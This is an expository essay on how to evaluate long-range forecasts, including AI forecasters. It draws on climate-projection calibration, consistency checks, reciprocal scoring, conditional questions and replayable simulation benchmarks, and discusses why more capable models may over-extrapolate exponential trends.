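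The method uses the reliability diagram of the seasonal forecasts to adjust climate projections. In an invented example, climate models project that 60% of winters late in this century will be as dry as the driest third of winters today. The scientist looks up the seasonal forecasts that gave a dry winter a 60% chance. If only 40% of those winters were dry, the projection drops to 40%. If a third of winters were dry whatever the forecast, the projection drops to 33%, which means no change from today. Palmer's *Towards the Seamless Prediction of Weather and Climate* gives dry winters in northern Europe as a real case. The seasonal forecasts there were poorly calibrated, so Palmer discounted the high probabilities in the climate projections.

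Other climate scientists objected that a model might make good seasonal forecasts but bad projections for 2100, because seasonal forecasts predict natural variation within the present climate, whereas the projections estimate how the climate responds to more greenhouse gas. *Two Time Scales for the Price of One (Almost)* (Goddard, Hurrell and colleagues, 2012) also stresses that even seasonal and decadal prediction differ in important ways.

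Palmer and Weisheimer (2018), in *A Simple Pedagogical Model Linking Initial-Value Reliability with Trustworthiness*, answer the objection with an imaginary machine. Balls dropped onto a ridge roll down channels into a left or a right cup. The real machine's channels have a twist that is missing from the model of it. Half the balls land in each cup in both versions, so the model's long-run averages are perfect. But when a fan, which represents greenhouse gases, blows across the machine, it pushes more balls into the left cup in one version and into the right cup in the other. The averages with the fan off don't reveal the model's error, but forecasts of single drops do, because for some starting points the model predicts one cup with certainty and the ball always lands in the other.

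Palmer and Weisheimer's machine shows that short-range forecasts can expose a fault that averages hide. It doesn't show how often this happens, because they built it so that one missing twist causes both the short-range and the long-range errors. They claim that good short-range calibration is necessary, but certainly not sufficient, for trusting the long-range response.

They also cite a test by Matsueda and colleagues, who treated a fine-grid climate model as if it were the real world. Correcting a coarser version of the model based on its record in seasonal forecasting brought its climate projections closer to those of the fine version. This is encouraging, but the test could not detect faults that both versions share.

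The gap between the two lead times also matters. Palmer and Weisheimer found that ECMWF's forecasts of dry weeks in Europe were well calibrated for days 4 to 11 but had almost no useful calibration for days 12 to 18. Using the record for days 4 to 11 to correct the forecasts for days 12 to 18 would have changed them very little. The record to use for an AI's five-year forecast is therefore the one at the longest lead time available. A bad record at that lead time is a much stronger reason to move the forecast towards the base rate than a good record is to leave it alone.

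### Scoring old warming projections twice

A projection of global warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people will emit and how strongly the climate will respond. Climate scientists can reasonably be expected to get only the second right. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) therefore scored 17 old projections, the earliest from 1970, in two ways.

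The first test compared the projected temperature trend with the observed one. The second compared warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre. For both the projection and the real world, they calculated

implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A projection passed a test if the 95% interval for its difference from the observations included zero.

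Ten of the 17 projections passed as stated, and 14 passed after the correction for forcing, which changed five from fail to pass and one from pass to fail.

The best-known of the five is the middle scenario that NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. It projected about 54% more warming than occurred, and critics still cite it as a failure. But its forcing also rose 27% faster than the real forcing, so it overestimated warming per unit of forcing by only roughly 21% (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the margin of error.

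The correction had the opposite effect on the 1970 projection, lowering its skill against a forecast of no change from 0.91 to 0.41. Several models of that decade assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the temperatures came out right. The correction changed which projections scored well, but the average skill across all 17 was 0.69 both before and after it.

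The count of 14 slightly overstates how well the projections did. Uncertainty about the real forcing widens many of the intervals, which makes the test easier to pass. Three of the 17 projections are also scenarios from a single model, Hansen's. Two of them passed the second test and one failed, because its forcing hardly rose after 2000 and the method doesn't work when inputs are that far from reality. "No change" was a fair reference in the early 1970s, when many people thought the world had been cooling, but by the 1990s a continuation of recent warming would have been a harder reference to beat.

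### The same correction for an AI timeline

A forecast of AI progress often has the same two parts. The forecaster assumes that computing power will grow at some rate, and that more computing power will raise capability by some amount. An evaluator can score these two assumptions separately.

Suppose AI systems can complete software tasks that take a person 10 hours, and two forecasters predict what that figure will be in four years. Both expect the computing power used in training to grow 256-fold, which is eight doublings. Farid thinks each doubling of computing power adds 0.375 doublings of task length, and Greta thinks it adds 0.75. Computing power actually grows only 16-fold, or four doublings, and the task length reaches 80 hours, or three doublings.

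| | Growth in computing power | Task doublings per doubling of computing power | Forecast as stated | Forecast with actual computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 256-fold | 0.375 | 80 hours | 28 hours |
| Greta | 256-fold | 0.75 | 640 hours | 80 hours |
| What happened | 16-fold | 0.75 | 80 hours | 80 hours |

Farid's forecast of the task length in year four is exactly right, and Greta's is eight times too high. After the correction, Greta's is exactly right and Farid's is far too low. Farid made two errors that cancelled, as the modellers of the 1970s did, and nobody should expect them to cancel again. Both scores are still worth publishing, because Farid's original forecast was more useful to anyone who needed to know the task length in year four.

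The correction is less reliable for AI than for climate, because AI capability also rises for reasons other than computing power. Suppose that better algorithms add one doubling of task length over the four years regardless of computing power, and that each doubling of computing power adds only 0.5. Four doublings of computing power then give 1 + 2 = 3 doublings of task length, which matches what the evaluator saw. Eight would have given 1 + 4 = 5, or 320 hours, so Greta's forecast of 640 would have been wrong even if computing power had grown as expected. Her corrected score is perfect partly because computing power happened to double four times instead of eight.

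More capable AI also brings in revenue that pays for more computing power, so a forecaster who misjudges the effect of computing power on AI capability will probably misjudge the growth of computing power too. Climate scientists mostly don't have to worry about this kind of feedback, because warming does little to change emissions over a few decades.

Both scores require the forecaster to have written down the inputs and the formula at the start. A bare answer such as "2031" contains no inputs to correct, and a forecaster who supplies the assumptions afterwards can always blame the inputs for an error. An AI forecaster can state its assumptions for thousands of questions with little extra work, so developers have no good reason to archive only the final probability.

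### Consistency checks

Some errors are visible on the day of the forecast. If an AI gives a 60% chance that a treaty will be in force in 2035 and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one of the two numbers is off by ten percentage points or more.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into an automatic test. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. Another is that

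P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B)

They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event at p and its negation at q, this is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

which is zero when p + q = 1 and about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%. They counted anything at or above 0.01 as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the negation rule on more than half of the pairs.

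Consistency correlated fairly well with accuracy. The correlation between a forecaster's overall inconsistency and its Brier score was 0.62 or 0.85 on questions from forecasting platforms, depending on the measure of inconsistency, and 0.49 or 0.66 on questions generated from news articles. Errors on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so consistency was a somewhat better guide to accuracy than general ability. Violations of the conditional probability rule had the strongest correlations with Brier scores, at 0.69 to 0.92. Violations of the negation rule had a correlation of 0.60 or more on one set of questions and a negative correlation on the other.

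These figures come from a small group of 2024 models and questions that settled that summer, so they aren't direct evidence about forecasts for 2035. A forecaster can also easily satisfy the rules without knowing anything. One who always says 50% passes the negation rule, though it fails the conditional one because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A forecaster with a wrong but coherent picture of the world passes all ten. For example, the forecasts from the one who doubled the monthly risk in the earlier compounding example would contain no contradictions.

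Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by removing its contradictions. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used in the correction, but not reliably so on other rules, and they became no more accurate. Yuan and colleagues' method, which did improve accuracy, also used the forecaster's written reasoning. If developers train models to be consistent, consistency will probably become a worse sign of accuracy.

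Consistency checks can therefore prove that an AI has made an error, but passing them is only weak evidence of accuracy. The same group has published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that will be settled by the end of 2028, which will allow a better test of long-range forecasts. Anyone who saved an AI's answers can then check whether consistency went along with accuracy over several years.

### Intermediate indicators

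An evaluator can also ask about earlier events on the way to the distant one. Suppose an AI gives a 20% chance that a government will take over a leading AI company by 2035, and a 25% chance that the country's legislature will pass a law permitting it by 2028. If the law passes, the AI's forecast for 2035 would rise to 50%, and if not, it would fall to 10%. (The average is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, as it should be.)

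The value of such an indicator is how much it is expected to move the long-range forecast. The variance of the updated forecast is

0.25 × (0.5 − 0.2)² + 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.03

out of a total uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the indicator would settle about a fifth of the question seven years early. An indicator that moved the forecast to 21% or 19% with equal odds would settle less than a thousandth of it.

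With enough questions of this kind, we can use the 2028 outcomes to check whether the AI understands the early part of the path to a takeover, but not whether 50% and 10% were the right updates. The AI based those updates on its view of how laws lead to takeovers, which remains untested until 2035. The government might also find a route to a takeover that doesn't require a law.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest asking forecasters to judge how informative each early question is, and scoring them on how well they predict the judgments of other top forecasters. They acknowledge that the benefits might extend only one to five years ahead, but argue that the method would still be worthwhile.

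An experiment can measure whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting, if it runs long enough. According to the University of Waterloo's *The tournament*, experts, superforecasters and members of the public made forecasts for one, two and twenty years ahead, starting in spring 2022, on public health, war, the economy and climate change. By 2042 the results should show whether people who did well over one year also did well over twenty. AI developers could start a similar record now, but it would help people choose later forecasters only if skill at the two ranges turned out to be linked in general, and not just in the models of 2026.

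### Reciprocal scoring

Another proposal, reciprocal scoring, does not use outcomes. Forecasters earn points for predicting what other good forecasters will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on questions whose outcomes became known. They randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper score, or a control group with neither. The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, reports that people under reciprocal scoring spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those under the proper score. So the method can motivate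 people to work hard on questions that won't be settled for years.

The review also points out that the experiment was not quite reciprocal, because participants predicted the forecasts of a separate group of superforecasters who were not trying to predict theirs. In the second study, two teams of experienced forecasters did predict each other's forecasts, but the questions were about how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a policy, so we can't check whether the teams were right.

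Reciprocal scoring fails when good forecasters share an error, because it rewards people for suppressing dissent on the questions where dissent would be most valuable. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level Olympiad score by 2025. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who said 40% would have received a penalty of (0.40 − 0.023)² = 0.14, while one who repeated the consensus would have received none. Once AI had reached gold, the Brier scores were 0.36 for the dissenter and 0.95 for the consensus.

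Agreement between forecasters is even weaker evidence of skill when the forecasters are AI systems, because two systems built on the same language model can predict each other almost perfectly whether or not their forecasts are accurate. Scoring an AI by how closely it matches a human panel avoids that problem and can quickly weed out poor systems. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones, which took the original superforecasting project nine months. Comparing people with proven forecasters takes much less time. But a system that forecasts better than the panel will score worse than one that copies it.

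### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks what will happen if something else happens first, such as whether AI will complete 80-hour tasks by 2030 if computing power grows at least 16-fold. Like the analysis by Hausfather and colleagues, it tests the assumed effect of an input without requiring the forecaster to predict that input, but it accounts for the input in advance rather than afterwards.

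A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, only about 100 of 1,000 forecasts can be scored. The conditions that matter most for long-range planning, such as a war between major powers, are often ones we hope never occur, and if they don't, the forecasts that depend on them can't be scored.

A correct conditional forecast can also mislead about causes. Alexander uses the example of whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may well be yes even if the win doesn't hurt the economy, because a bad economy in 2026 makes a win more likely and then continues into 2027. One remedy is to ask for forecasts under every combination of the other relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to work through but feasible for an AI. At least one company already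 does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore not enough reason to trust an AI's answers about what a policy would do.

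### Worlds that can be replayed

Real history runs only once, so an evaluator cannot tell whether 30% was the right forecast for an event. The institute's *ForecastBench-Sim* instead tests forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv, a city simulator and a model of disease spread, which can all be rerun many times from the same saved position. The researchers stop a game, give the AI a written report on its state, and ask about later turns. They then replay the game 1,000 times with different random numbers and treat the share of replays in which the event occurs, q, as its true probability. A forecast of f gets a penalty of (f − q)².

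Replaying a question many times removes almost all of the luck. In the earlier calculation, detecting a Brier gap of 0.01 took about 1,760 real questions. With 1,000 replays, the margin of error on q is at most about three percentage points, so an error of ten points, which raises the expected Brier score by 0.01, can be detected with a single question.

The researchers can also measure things that real tests barely reach:

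- **Rare events.** In the city simulator, all 24 language models gave rare events too much probability. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30% for events that happened in 1.5% of replays. The size of the error depended on how the question was put.
- **New information.** After learning a true fact about the turns ahead in Freeciv, models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction when the fact mattered, but by the wrong amount. On average the fact didn't improve their forecasts at all.
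- **Causes.** Researchers can change one thing in the saved position and replay it. In the first version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, they changed a civilization's government or gave it 500 gold. In the disease model they vaccinated part of the population, and 23 models with complete answers all beat a reference that ignored the vaccine.

The AI models did poorly in Freeciv, where none beat the base rate from other games on questions with middling probabilities. The comparison is partly unfair, because the models saw neither the other games nor the full state of their own, and the researchers ran them at the lowest available reasoning setting. But in the disease model without vaccination, only 7 of the 24 AI models beat a textbook equation that used only the information in the report, so better forecasts were possible there.

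It is much less certain that skill in a game carries over to the real world. The game's ranking of models agreed closely with two live tests, Metaculus' FutureEval (a rank correlation of 0.90) and Prophet Arena (0.86), and weakly with ForecastBench (0.37). Much of that agreement could come from general ability, which helps in both settings. When the researchers controlled for general ability, the correlations fell to 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none differed significantly from zero. The game's civilizations also follow fixed rules, whereas governments and companies adapt. A replayable world is good for exposing general faults in how an AI handles probability, but it can't show whether the AI can forecast politics in 2035.

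### When the better short-range model does worse at long range

The most worrying result from these games is that more capable models tended to make better forecasts at short lead times but worse ones at long lead times. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked roughly 30 language models for ranges of possible values for quantities such as the size of a treasury, and compared the quality of the forecasts with an index of the models' general capability. The rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was 0.67 at 30 turns ahead and −0.42 at 210 turns.

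The same thing happened with measles in the United States from 1928 to 1962. Across 1,339 seasons in individual states, the correlation was 0.64 at two weeks and −0.41 at twenty weeks. The correlation was also negative for house prices 36 months after December 2005, just before the crash, though the researchers chose that period knowing the trend had broken.

To find the cause, the researchers invented two kinds of data series: one that grew exponentially, like an epidemic, and then turned down, and one that grew in a straight line and then dropped. More capable models did worse on the exponential series and better on the linear one. They were better at recognising exponential growth and extended it further, so their errors were larger when it stopped. Telling the models what the data represented helped only in some cases. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote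 that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions would not have revealed this. The more capable models still scored better on them at long range, because a question about whether a value will pass a threshold penalizes a slight overestimate as much as an absurd one.

Other results make this finding less certain. In the November version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, which scores forecasts against 1,000 replays instead of a single continuation, more capable models did better on numerical Freeciv questions at every lead time, up to 150 turns. That version also reports that models' upper estimates were usually too low. In the measles data, the number of cases at twenty weeks exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time, rather than the expected 25%. This is compatible with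 the original finding, since a few enormous overestimates can outweigh many small underestimates in the average score. But overestimates and underestimates need opposite corrections, and an evaluator with only short-range results could not tell which to make.

AI is progressing quickly, and that trend may or may not continue. As long as it does, forecasters who extend it score well on short-range tests.

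### What could take the place of physics

In climate science, the argument for judging long projections by evidence other than their outcomes relies on physical laws that hold at every lead time. For social and technical change, the best candidates for a similar basis are slow constraints and stable relationships. For example, everyone who will be 30 in 2036 is already alive, power stations take years to build, constitutions fix the dates of elections, and companies respond to profit in any decade.

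The strongest argument in favour comes from climate projections. The simple models of the 1970s could not have forecast a day's weather, yet they projected decades of warming fairly well, because one slowly growing input drives the global average and the daily details cancel out. AI may be similar. Nobody can say which laboratory will release which model in 2030, but total computing power may still predict roughly what the best model can do. The nuclear specialists' lead over 25 years suggests that knowledge of slow constraints can help greatly in political forecasting too. On this view, a forecaster's short-range record hardly matters, and the evaluator should test the relationship on which the forecast depends.

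The strongest argument against using short-range results to judge long-range AI forecasts is that no physical law keeps the underlying relationships constant. Carbon dioxide will absorb heat in 2100 just as it does now, but the link between computing power and capability is a pattern in a few years of data, from a period when people were also improving algorithms. People also act on forecasts. A credible prediction of a chip shortage leads companies to build factories, which may prevent the shortage. Many of the questions that matter most depend on decisions by a few people, too few for individual differences to average out. Open Philanthropy makes a similar distinction between grants that depend on stable long-run trends and questions such as which party will hold a majority, which are hard to predict even one election ahead. Climate scientists still disagree about whether seasonal forecasts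 help them assess projections for 2100, even though the same physics applies to both.

The second argument seems stronger for political questions about AI, while the first could well hold for questions about capability. An evaluator can test the first without waiting for 2035, because AI progress sped up in 2024. The evaluator could estimate the relationship between computing power and capability using data from before then alone, put in the computing power that developers used afterwards, and see whether it predicts the results of 2025 and 2026. If it does, the relationship held through at least one change of pace. If it doesn't, a forecast that relies on it until 2035 rests on little more than the trend.
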